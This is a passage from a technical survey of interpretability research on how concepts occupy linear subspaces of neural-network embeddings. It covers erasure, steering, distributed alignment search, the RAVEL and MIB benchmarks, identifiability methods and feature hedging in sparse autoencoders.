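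Non-uniqueness is a problem for studies that measure the shape of a concept's subspace or its angle to another subspace, because a different subspace from which the concept can be read equally well might give a different shape or angle. Many of these studies used estimators designed only for high retention. Naowarat and colleagues recommend drawing conclusions about shape or angle only when leakage is also low.

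Their results also show that disentanglement can be asymmetric. Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error rate for profession by about one percentage point, but erasing profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Profession has 28 values, so erasing it removes up to 27 dimensions, which gives more chances for overlap with gender. Some professions are also mostly male or mostly female, so the mean embeddings for professions probably contain some gender information, as group means do whenever labels co-occur.

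### Speakers and the size of a sweep

In the speech results, the dimension count depended heavily on which values were in the sample. HuBERT's phone subspaces worked fairly well on new data because the same 39 phones occurred throughout. The speaker subspaces were estimated from 40 people, and the probes then had to tell 40 other people apart. Every estimator retained less than 50% absolute accuracy on the new speakers' identities, and leakage exceeded 50%. When Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from the same speakers that the probes had to recognise, leakage fell to chance. A few dozen dimensions were therefore enough for 40 known speakers but not for speakers in general.

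They then used 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions r, up to all 768 in HuBERT's embeddings.

| Dimensions in the speaker subspace | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 600 | 78.3 | 5.3 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
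| 768 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

No row clearly gives the true size of the speaker subspace. Reaching 90% of the full speaker accuracy takes between 100 and 200 dimensions. Reducing leakage below 5% takes more than 600, and by then the erasure has clearly begun to damage phone information. By 400 dimensions, the subspace is already no longer purely about speakers, since a probe can identify the phone from it more than half the time.

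### Why counts for one concept disagree

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give three different counts of the dimensions that correctness takes in language models. They used embeddings from 11 models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They added directions one at a time, choosing those that varied most with the labels, and trained a probe at each step. Performance peaked at 2 to 8 dimensions. In GPT-2, the AUROC rose from 0.718 with one dimension to 0.758 with three, then fell to 0.621 with 32. In the largest model, it rose from 0.927 with one dimension to 0.951 with two, then fell to 0.939 with 32.

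A linear classifier for two groups uses a single probe vector, so it could read correctness from one direction within the eight dimensions as well as from all eight. These peaks therefore do not mean that reading correctness requires several dimensions. The extra dimensions help the classifier find the right direction, for example by cancelling noise in the first one. Beyond the peak, they mostly add noise that the classifier cannot learn to ignore from a limited number of labelled answers. With more answers, the peak might move.

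Alignment by intervention gave lower dimension counts. Cho and colleagues looked for subspaces where swapping the contents between a correct and an incorrect answer would flip the predicted correctness. The best subspace had one dimension in one model, three in three models and five in another. But scores were only slightly lower at other sizes. In GPT-2 Large, the score was 0.784 with one dimension and 0.750 with 32. A variant of this method, Boundless DAS, learns the size during the search.

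The third count was one, because projecting out a single direction reduced detection to chance in all five models that Cho and colleagues tested. They point out that this result doesn't show how many dimensions the mechanism has, since removing one direction is enough to hide any two-valued concept from linear probes. In their view, only the swapping experiment constrains estimates of how many dimensions the model uses.

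Similar caution applies to the claim that one direction captures the difference between reasoning and recall. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared 200 mathematics problems with 200 factual questions in a small language model with 1,024 dimensions. One direction separated the two groups as well as a probe on the whole embedding did, with an AUROC of 1.00. This result was guaranteed for the direction of the probe's own weights. The group-mean direction did equally well, which is more informative, but a classifier that saw only the words of the prompts reached 0.99, so the task was too easy to show whether further dimensions would help. In a version of the model with additional reinforcement learning, the AUROC was still 1.00, but the group-mean direction had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the original model's.

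Higher counts often cover many concepts together. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new case. They needed 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions to explain 98% of the squared covariance between the embeddings and the target outputs. Those dimensions covered 34 relations, or about two dimensions per relation.

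Tang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this subspace. Accuracy was 66.0% with consistent examples and 40.0% with scrambled ones. Copying 73 dimensions from the consistent run into the scrambled run raised accuracy to 60.5%, which restored 78.8% of the difference, while copying the other 4,023 dimensions restored none of it. In another test, random subspaces of the same size failed to switch the model from one relation to another. However, they intervened at layer 30 of 32, so close to the output that the embedding may already contain the answer. The 73 dimensions may therefore carry possible answers as well as the relation itself.

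The number of dimensions reported may also be a researcher's choice. Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, expressed 18 reasoning concepts in prose, code and mathematical notation, averaged the embeddings for each concept, and kept the 10 main axes along which the averages differed. Eighteen averages can differ along at most 17 dimensions, regardless of how the network represents reasoning.

| Concept | Criterion | Dimensions |
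|---|---|---|
| Size of a drawn shape (6 values) | 95% of variance among averages | 1 |
| Vertical position (10 values) | 95% of variance among averages | 4 |
| Correctness | Best probe performance | 2 to 8 |
| Correctness | Best result from swapping | 1 to 5 |
| Correctness | Erasure | 1 |
| Reasoning or recall | Matching the full probe | 1 |
| 18 reasoning concepts together | Fixed by the researchers | 10 |
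| 34 relations together | 98% of squared covariance | 68 to 73 |
| Speaker | 90% of full accuracy | 100 to 200 |
| Speaker | Leakage below 5% | 600 to 700 |

### Enough to read and enough to erase

Erasing a concept can take more dimensions than reading it, because reading needs only one good probe vector, or one set of them, while erasure has to make every possible probe fail. For example, if the average embeddings of small, medium and large objects are at (−1, 0), (0, 0.3) and (1, 0), the first axis is enough to read the size. But projecting out that axis leaves the medium average 0.3 away from the other two. If the noise along the second axis has a standard deviation of 0.05, a probe can still pick out medium objects almost perfectly. Erasure therefore has to remove every dimension along which the averages differ, including those that a variance threshold leaves out.

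The number of dimensions also depends on which directions one removes. LEACE erases gender from BERT using one dimension, by subtracting the difference between the group means. If one projects out probe directions instead, the first removal has almost no effect, and erasing gender completely may take many more.

Even LEACE guarantees complete erasure only on the data used to estimate the subspace. On new recordings, probes still identified the phone 29.6% of the time after erasure, compared with 7.8% for guessing. Erasure can fall much further short when the new data are of a different kind. Cho and colleagues found that a correctness probe trained on the misconception questions scored below chance on another collection of questions and answers, while a probe trained on that collection scored 0.99. The two probes' directions had a cosine of 0.08, so projecting out the first would probably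 leave correctness easy to read along the second.

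## Whether concepts can be changed separately

Someone who can read two concepts separately may still be unable to change them separately. Take the representation vectors that are 60 degrees apart, a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.5, 0.866), and their matched readouts b₁ = (1, −0.577) and b₂ = (0, 1.155). Adding a₁ to an embedding raises the reading of concept 1 by 1 and leaves the reading of concept 2 unchanged, because ⟨b₂, a₁⟩ = 0. Adding b₁ raises the reading of concept 1 by 1.33 but also lowers the reading of concept 2 by 0.67, because ⟨b₂, b₁⟩ = −0.67. Steering with the weights of even an excellent probe for concept 1 would therefore lower the reading of concept 2 by half as much as it raises the reading of concept 1.

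Adding a vector v changes the readings by Bᵀv. To raise the reading of concept i by t without changing the others, v must have an inner product of t with b_i and 0 with the other probe vectors. With matched readouts, the shortest such vector is t·a_i, so steering should use the representation vector a_i rather than the probe vector b_i that reads the concept.

The rule assumes that the network's later layers read the embedding with the same matched readouts. If they use a₁ and a₂ as their probe vectors instead, adding a₁ also raises the network's reading of concept 2 by 0.5. Adding b₁ raises concept 1 by 1 and doesn't change concept 2, so b₁ becomes the better steering vector. The right vector therefore depends on how the network reads its embeddings, which a researcher can't determine from probes alone. At the last layer of a language model, the readouts are known because they are the word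 vectors. At inner layers, one has to intervene and observe the effect on the output, as Erogullari and colleagues did with neckties and timestamps.

### Swapping part of an embedding

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) used intervention to search for a concept's subspace. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), starts from a hypothesis about which facts the network computes on the way to its answer.

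1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record an embedding from each run.
2. Rotate both embeddings with the same orthogonal matrix.
3. Replace r coordinates of the rotated base embedding with those of the rotated source embedding.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish processing the base input.
5. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted output more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

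If the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace that the rotation picks out, the new embedding is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + UU^\top (x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}}).$$

The score is the share of swaps, on new pairs of inputs, that produce the predicted output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate why the rotation matters with a small network that computes "P and Q". It rotates the two inputs, each 0 or 1, by 20 degrees and answers "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. The base input (0, 1) has the embedding (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) has the embedding (0.60, 1.28). If the first number stored P, copying it from the source to the base would change the answer to "true". But the copy gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Rotating the embeddings back by 20 degrees makes the first number exactly P, and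 the same swap then changes the answer to "true". A researcher who tested only individual neurons would have wrongly rejected the hypothesis that the network represents P and Q separately.

DAS reached 100% on two larger tasks. In one, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The hypothesis was that the model computes the relation between the two differing words, such as "dog" and "mammal". Geiger and colleagues found that the matching subspace split into a representation of each word, so the perfect score came from storing the two words together, not from computing their relation.

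DAS also forces subspaces to be orthogonal when it searches for several concepts at once, because it assigns each concept its own coordinates in one rotated space. Finding orthogonal subspaces with DAS is therefore not evidence that the network represents the concepts orthogonally.

For concepts that do overlap, the constraint makes clean swaps impossible. Take the 60-degree pair again, with a network that reads it through the matched readouts, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the source and base values of the two concepts. A swap along a₁ changes concept 1 by Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂, so half of the difference in concept 2 leaks into it. A swap along b₁ changes concept 1 by exactly Δ₁ but also changes concept 2 by −0.5Δ₁. The exact swap measures along one vector and writes along the other:

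$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + a_1\,\langle b_1,\, x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{base}}\rangle.$$

This is an oblique operation, like the projection LEACE uses for erasure. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) describes a more general form of DAS in which the matrix only has to be invertible, which allows oblique swaps.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

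In the original method, the researcher picks r. For an embedding of 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would train a separate rotation for every r from 1 to 1,024, so in practice people try a few values and may miss the best one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made r part of the training in a version called Boundless DAS. Each concept gets a stretch of the rotated coordinates between two movable boundaries. Coordinate k takes a fraction of its value from the source and the rest from the base, and that fraction is

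$$M_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{k-l}{\beta}\right)\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{u-k}{\beta}\right),$$

where l and u are the lower and upper boundaries. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. As training proceeds, β shrinks towards zero, and each coordinate ends up either fully swapped or untouched.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of determining whether a price lay between two limits. If Alpaca checks each limit separately, swapping the result of one check should change the answer in predictable ways. The best swaps for this hypothesis matched the predictions about 85% of the time, as often as Alpaca answered correctly. For two other hypotheses, including one in which Alpaca computes the midpoint of the range, the best swaps matched about 72% of the time, although the baseline from random rotations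 was higher (60% against 50%).

### RAVEL

The price task tests whether a network uses a concept, but not whether a swap damages other concepts. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests both, covering five types of entity with several attributes each.

| Entity type | Number of entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
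| Nobel laureate | 928 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, third-person singular, pronunciation |
| Physical object | 563 | Category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, industry, workplace, gender bias |

Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping the subspace should change the answer from Europe to Asia, but the same swap in the prompt "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. The cause score is the percentage of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and the isolation score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged. RAVEL's overall score is the average of the two.

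Ordinary DAS training rewards only changes to the target. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for side effects, which they call a multi-task objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{iso}}(A^*).$$

Here A is the target attribute and k is the number of attributes the entity has. The first term is small when the swap gives A the source's value, and the other terms are small when the remaining attributes keep their base values.

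They tested eight methods on Llama2-7B, using entities and prompts for which the model usually knew the answers. One test used new entities and the other used new prompts.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole embedding | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from linear erasure | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected single coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
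| Selected single coordinates, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An intervention that does nothing would score about 50, because it would leave nearly every other attribute intact and change almost none of the targets. Against that baseline, the sparse autoencoder and the erasure subspace achieved very little separate control, and even multi-task DAS scored only 10 to 16 points higher.

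The averages also obscure a trade-off between isolation and cause. For new cities, the multi-task objective raised isolation from 51.3 to 89.8 but lowered cause from 73.0 to 57.1. For new verbs, the DAS subspace for the past tense changed the past tense 92% of the time but preserved the other attributes only 12% of the time. With the multi-task objective, the figures were 1% and 88%, so the trained swap was little better than leaving the embedding unchanged. This is unsurprising, since a swap that changes the past tense to "sang" will almost inevitably introduce "sings" as well.

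Among city attributes, multi-task DAS could separate language from continent but could not fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model rather than from one training objective. The average isolation score for latitude was still 91 because longitude is only one of five attributes that count towards it.

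Separation may not be the right goal for country and language. A model may infer a city's language from its country, in which case changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese. RAVEL counts that as a failure. It also requires Paris's continent to remain Europe when its country is changed to Japan.

Separation also depended on the layer. For "country", isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score but lowered the isolation score. Multi-task DAS did well with about 4% of the 4,096 dimensions, but 512 or 2,048 dimensions usually gave the best balance between the two scores. Huang and colleagues searched for each attribute's subspace separately, so the subspaces could overlap. Three subspaces of 2,048 dimensions each cannot all be orthogonal to one another in a 4,096-dimensional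 space, so a good RAVEL score does not imply that attributes occupy orthogonal subspaces.

### Later results on separate control

DAS needs a researcher to choose which word's embedding to alter, and Huang and colleagues always used the last token of the entity's name. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a second network to make this choice. The network takes a description such as "the country of a city", along with the model's embeddings of both prompts, and selects the positions to swap and a 128-dimensional subspace. On Llama3-8B it scored 84.7 on RAVEL, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. The gains were largest for verbs (from 77 to 96) and cities (from 67 to 82).

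A second network this powerful might add information to the model instead of finding what is already there. Sun and colleagues had to hide from it which attribute the question asked about, because otherwise it could learn to intervene only when the question was about the target. They also built a symmetric version, reasoning that a concept should be read from and written to the same location. It scored 76.9 overall, barely above multi-task DAS, keeping the whole gain for cities (84) but falling to 63 on verbs. The improvement for cities therefore looks like better localisation, while the original version's verb result depends on reading from one place and writing to another. HyperDAS also gave latitude and longitude nearly the same subspace, which is consistent with the earlier difficulty in separating them.

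*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on several tasks, including a part of RAVEL with three city attributes. About half of the swaps should change the answer and the rest should not, so a method gains little by always or never changing it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Llama-3.1-8B at each method's best layer.

| What the swap exchanges | Continent | Country | Language |
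|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected single coordinates | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS subspace | 83 | 64 | 70 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and the results in Gemma-2 were similar. Country was the hardest attribute to change separately in Llama, as one would expect if the model derives the other two attributes from it. Across the benchmark's tasks, sparse autoencoder features did no better than single coordinates of the embedding.

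Concepts can also be separate because they sit in different layers. On multiple-choice science questions, Mueller and colleagues tried to change the position of the right answer in the list and the letter attached to it. Each of two models had a layer where swapping the whole embedding changed the letter correctly every time, without a special subspace. Whole-embedding swaps changed the position correctly 72% to 74% of the time, compared with 84% to 88% for DAS.

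The benchmark also includes a clear failure on addition. If a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, then copying "no carry" from the sum 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. The best DAS subspace produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in Llama and 35% in Gemma, compared with 45% and 35% for whole-embedding swaps. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly. Feucht and colleagues found circles for sums in the same Llama model, which makes it plausible that the model has no carry variable.

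### Embeddings that the network never produces

A swap combines parts of two natural embeddings, but the result may be unlike anything the network normally computes. Grant and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Suppose the embeddings of one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. For every shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates, at least one pair of embeddings gives a point outside the shape. In a box, every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the others, which is not true of concepts that constrain one another, such as a city's country and continent.

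The problem also occurs in practice. Grant and colleagues tested Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoder reconstruction and adding mean differences. All three methods produced embeddings that differed from natural ones more than natural embeddings differed from each other.

Some departures from natural embeddings are harmless. If the next layer doesn't use a direction, moving along it changes nothing, and if a layer uses only the sign of a number, its exact size doesn't matter. But a departure can also make an intervention succeed for the wrong reason, and Grant and colleagues credit Makelov and co-workers with showing that this can happen with DAS. For example, suppose that the first coordinate of an embedding is 1 or −1 depending on a concept, but later layers don't use it. The second coordinate would affect the output, but it is 0 for every natural input. Swapping the component along the diagonal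 between the two axes from a source at (1, 0) into a base at (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. DAS would identify a subspace that controls the concept, although the network never uses the concept.

Simple steering can move embeddings outside their natural range. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, adding the mean difference between classes A and B makes the network classify one B input as A, but only by activating a unit that stays at zero for every natural input. They also show that such a change can seem harmless in one context and produce a third class in another. Testing every context is impossible, so they recommend reporting how far interventions move embeddings from their natural range.

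Their remedy adds a second term to the training objective. For each swap, they average natural embeddings that already have the combination of values the swap should produce, and penalise the distance between the swapped embedding and this average. In the Alpaca experiment, adding a small amount of this penalty moved the swapped embeddings closer to natural ones with no loss of accuracy. On artificial data, a version of the penalty restricted to the concepts' own subspaces reduced the departure from 0.032 to 0.007. Subspaces found this way also worked better on classes absent from training.

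The penalty needs natural examples of the target combination. No such examples exist for a city in Japan that is also in Europe, so the penalty is least usable where concepts are most closely tied. Grant and colleagues also caution that smaller departures only make hidden pathways less likely, and that they have no general test for which departures are harmful.

### Predicting errors from overlap

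If overlapping concepts interfere inside a working network, the network should make more mistakes when it has to combine them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this without intervening. For a set S of concepts that a task combines, they define interference as

$$\mathrm{CI}(S) = \max_{i\in S}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}|\cos(a_i,a_j)|.$$

For two concepts, the measure of expected difficulty is half the absolute cosine between their vectors. The vectors are estimated from inputs that contain each concept separately, so combinations can be ranked before the model is run on any of them.

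The first experiment used small transformers trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". Accuracy on new commands was lowest where interference was highest, except in models that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

They then tested two-step questions such as "the birth year of the author of 1984", keeping only those where the model could answer both steps separately. They compared the embeddings of the two steps, "the author of 1984" and "the birth year of George Orwell". When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between a group's interference and its accuracy was −0.855 in Llama-3.2-3B. Grouping averages out much of the variation between individual questions, so interference predicts whether a single answer is correct less well than it predicts a group's accuracy.

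In a third test, the model had to recall a fact in a language other than English. Lu and colleagues took the fact's vector from the English question and represented the other language by a subspace estimated from 1,200 texts. Facts that overlapped more with a language's subspace were harder to recall in that language. This held for every language in three models, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

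The results are a problem for the view that overlap is harmless with the right readouts. Matched readouts would cancel the cross-talk, so either the network's own readouts are imperfect or noise makes them unreliable when vectors are close. Lu and colleagues favour an explanation combining compression with noise. But the evidence is correlational, and two steps with similar embeddings may be hard to combine for some other reason. The vectors are also embeddings of whole questions, which the researchers had to correct for differences between types of prompt. A stronger test would be to move the vectors apart inside the model and check whether the errors disappear.

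### Why steering varies between inputs

The same steering vector often works on one input and fails on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to overlap. They take an input's embedding x and an embedding x_c that expresses the target concept in fluent text. The difference between them defines an axis, which is the ideal direction for steering this particular input. It is also a sum of contributions from many concepts:

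$$x_c - x = \sum_i \alpha_i a_i.$$

Each contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The contributions add up to a vector on the axis, so their perpendicular parts must cancel.

Researchers usually estimate a steering vector from many examples, so it deviates from any single input's axis and disturbs this balance. Gao and colleagues describe the deviation within a plane perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept, and the other is the main direction among the remaining concepts. If the deviation points into a sector where the target outweighs the others combined, it helps the target concept appear in the output. In other sectors, it weakens or delays the concept. The hypothesis is named after the shape formed by the axis and the plane around it.

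Gao and colleagues prove that one can estimate the size of the miss from the steering vector and the axis, but not its sector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference between embeddings. For example, if three concept vectors of equal length lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, adding the first is the same as subtracting the other two, so one cannot tell from the difference alone whether an input gained concept 1 or lost concepts 2 and 3.

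Experiments with 100 concepts and several models reportedly show the predicted structure. The hypothesis would also explain the observation that a direction which separates examples well does not reliably steer well. But finding the axis requires an embedding that already expresses the concept, so the hypothesis explains failures afterwards better than it predicts them. Some variation in steering success would also occur without any overlap. If a concept appears in the output once its reading passes zero, a vector that raises the reading by 1 will succeed on an input that starts at −0.5 and fail on one that starts at −2.

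## Whether overlapping directions can be found without labels

The corrections for co-occurrence rely on labels, which nobody has for every concept that a network stores. Unsupervised methods look for concept directions in the embeddings themselves. They can succeed only if the directions are identifiable, meaning that the data and the method's assumptions allow just one answer, apart from the order and scale of the concepts. (Doubling a representation vector and halving the concept's values always gives the same embeddings.)

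The linear model x = Az is not identifiable by itself. For any invertible matrix M,

$$x = Az = (AM^{-1})(Mz),$$

so the columns of AM⁻¹ explain the embeddings as well as the true representation vectors do.

### Covariance and independence

Suppose that the values of "red" and "round" are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and that their representation vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If A is the matrix with these vectors as columns, the covariance matrix of the embeddings is AAᵀ. Replacing A with AR, where R is any rotation, gives ARRᵀAᵀ, which is the same matrix, so covariance cannot identify the true vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal axes of greatest variance, instead returns the directions "red plus round", (1.6, 0.8), and "red minus round", (0.4, −0.8). *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022)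 explains that PCA recovers concepts only if they are uncorrelated, differ in variance and have orthogonal directions.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, and it can determine the rotation. Suppose two concepts are each 1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of each other. After whitening, the four combinations lie at the corners of a square. If the axes match the concepts, one coordinate gives no information about the other. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because one is 0 whenever the other is 1.41 or −1.41. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for the axes that make the coordinates independent, and it works even when the original vectors overlap. It fails if two or more concepts have Gaussian (bell-curve) values, because a round Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation.

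ICA also has trouble with correlated concepts. Like concept whitening, it makes their readings uncorrelated, so it cannot return the correct ones.

### Clues from the pixels

Leemann and colleagues rely on how concepts affect pixels, so they don't need assumptions about how the concepts are distributed. Small changes to a bird's head colour and wing colour, for example, affect different pixels. If a probe reads only head colour, its gradient, which measures how its output responds to each pixel, should cover only the head. The gradient of a probe that mixes the two concepts covers both regions. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) therefore looks for probe vectors whose gradients share no pixels. The proof that this recovers the concepts assumes that the encoder ignores image changes that no concept produces.

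DMA cannot handle concepts that affect the same pixels, such as the colour and width of a bar. A second method, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), only requires the gradients to be orthogonal. This alone leaves some ambiguity, because if two concepts have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), their sum and difference have gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are also orthogonal. If the second concept's gradient is twice as long in another image, the same mixtures have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) there. Their inner product is −3, so they are no longer orthogonal and IMA can rule them out. IMA therefore needs images in which the relative lengths of the gradients differ.

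Both methods behaved as predicted on artificial images built to satisfy one set of conditions and violate the other. Leemann and colleagues then used Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six concepts, and selected images so that two concepts were correlated. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on whether each direction it found predicted exactly one true concept and each concept was predicted by exactly one direction. The largest gain was for an autoencoder called BetaVAE when floor and background colours were correlated.

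| Directions in BetaVAE's embeddings | Score |
|---|---|
| PCA | 0.263 |
| The embedding's own axes | 0.497 |
| ICA | 0.574 |
| IMA | 0.617 |
| DMA | 0.641 |

DMA scored 29% higher than the embedding's own axes, but only 12% higher than ICA. It did best in 11 of 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair.

The ranking of the methods depended on how correlated the concepts were. In a small image classifier with no added correlation, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. When floor and background colours were correlated, ICA fell to 0.311 and DMA scored 0.392, which is better but still poor. In another test with Gaussian concepts, DMA and IMA outperformed BetaVAE's own axes up to a correlation of about 0.85 but not beyond it, possibly because the network had merged the two concepts. DMA and IMA also assume as many dimensions as concepts, which rules out superposition. In addition, text has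 no obvious equivalent of separate image regions.

### Several data sets in place of labels

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, get the missing information from data sets that emphasise different concepts. Suppose someone has a base collection of images and makes a second collection by keeping those that look dark red. Let y be an image's true redness and t₁ the target. If judgements of redness have Gaussian errors with variance σ², the logarithm of the ratio between an image's frequency in the second collection and in the first is

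$$-\frac{(y-t_1)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The base distribution cancels out, including any correlation between redness and other concepts. A third collection, of pale red images with target t₂, has a similar formula. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\frac{(t_1-t_2)\,y}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

which is redness up to scale and a constant shift. A classifier trained to tell the collections apart estimates these ratios, so it can recover redness without a redness label on any image.

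The general theorem shows that m + 2 data sets are enough to recover m concepts, even if each data set selects for several concepts at once and nobody records which ones. For every pair of concepts, some data set must select for the first but not the second, because no method can separate concepts that always occur together. Recovering five chosen concepts takes seven data sets, while methods that recover every underlying factor would need about 1,000 data sets for 1,000 factors.

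The theorem identifies the readings but not the angles between directions, because any invertible transformation of the underlying space fits the data equally well. It also requires linearly independent concepts, so there cannot be more concepts than dimensions. In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered readings had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues checked two CLIP image encoders and found that images of each shape clustered around a plane, as the theory assumes. But they used labels to find the directions, so this result is better evidence for the linear model than for recovery without labels.

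### What sparsity adds

If only a few concepts are active in each embedding, their directions can be identified even when there are more concepts than dimensions. When one concept is active at a time, the embeddings lie on lines, one along each concept's direction. When s concepts are active at a time, the embeddings lie in s-dimensional subspaces, and two subspaces that share a single concept usually intersect only along that concept's direction.

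*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that each embedding combines at most s of m concepts, that sparse recovery is possible, and that the data richly cover every combination of s concepts. It proves that no other set of m directions can then reproduce all the embeddings with s active at a time, and that any smaller set needs at least 2s active directions for some inputs. For example, someone who usually sees trees beside sidewalks might invent one word for the pair, but describing a tree alone would then take a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so the invented word saves nothing. The theorem allows concepts to be correlated, as long as they also occur apart.

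Sparse autoencoders are the usual way to search for such directions. They compute

$$\hat z = \sigma\big(B^\top (x-c)+\beta\big), \qquad \hat x = \hat A\hat z + c,$$

where each entry of ẑ is called a latent, the columns of B are the encoder vectors, and the columns of Â are the decoder vectors. The function σ sets most latents to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂, often with a penalty on the total size of the latents.

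Training may not find the true concepts even when they are the unique solution. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true concepts are an optimal solution when they are extremely sparse and the autoencoder is wide enough. But *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a preregistered test with 256 known concepts in which none of 200 trained autoencoders recovered them all. In one comparison of sparsity penalties, the best setting matched an average of only 23 concepts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90.

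### Feature hedging

An autoencoder with fewer latents than concepts has a further problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates with two concepts and one latent. Let "animal" and "dog" have orthogonal representation vectors of length 1. Only "animal" is active in 30% of inputs, both are active in 10%, and neither is active in the rest. The latent uses the same unit vector for encoding and decoding, with no added constants. Ideally, this vector would equal the animal vector. The average squared error would then be 0.1, all from the missing dog vectors.

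Now tilt the latent towards "dog" by a small angle φ, in radians. The error on inputs with only "animal" grows by about φ², while the error on inputs with both shrinks by about 2φ. For a small enough tilt, the gain outweighs the loss. The exact average error is

$$0.3\sin^2\varphi + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\varphi),$$

and it is smallest, at 0.07, when φ is about 17 degrees. The best reconstruction therefore comes from a mixture of the two concepts. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. If both concepts are active in 30% of inputs and "animal" alone in 10%, the best angle is 40 degrees, close to an equal mixture.

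They also trained autoencoders with one latent and learned constants, varying how the second concept depended on the first.

| Second concept | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | The first concept | None needed |
| Occurs only with the first | The first plus part of the second | Does not help |
| Positively correlated | The first plus part of the second | Can remove the mixing if correlation is weak |
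| Negatively correlated | The first minus part of the second | Does not help |

The penalty works for positive correlation because a mixed latent also becomes active when the second concept occurs alone, which increases the penalty. If the second concept never occurs alone, there is no such increase. With two latents, the autoencoder learned both correlated concepts correctly.

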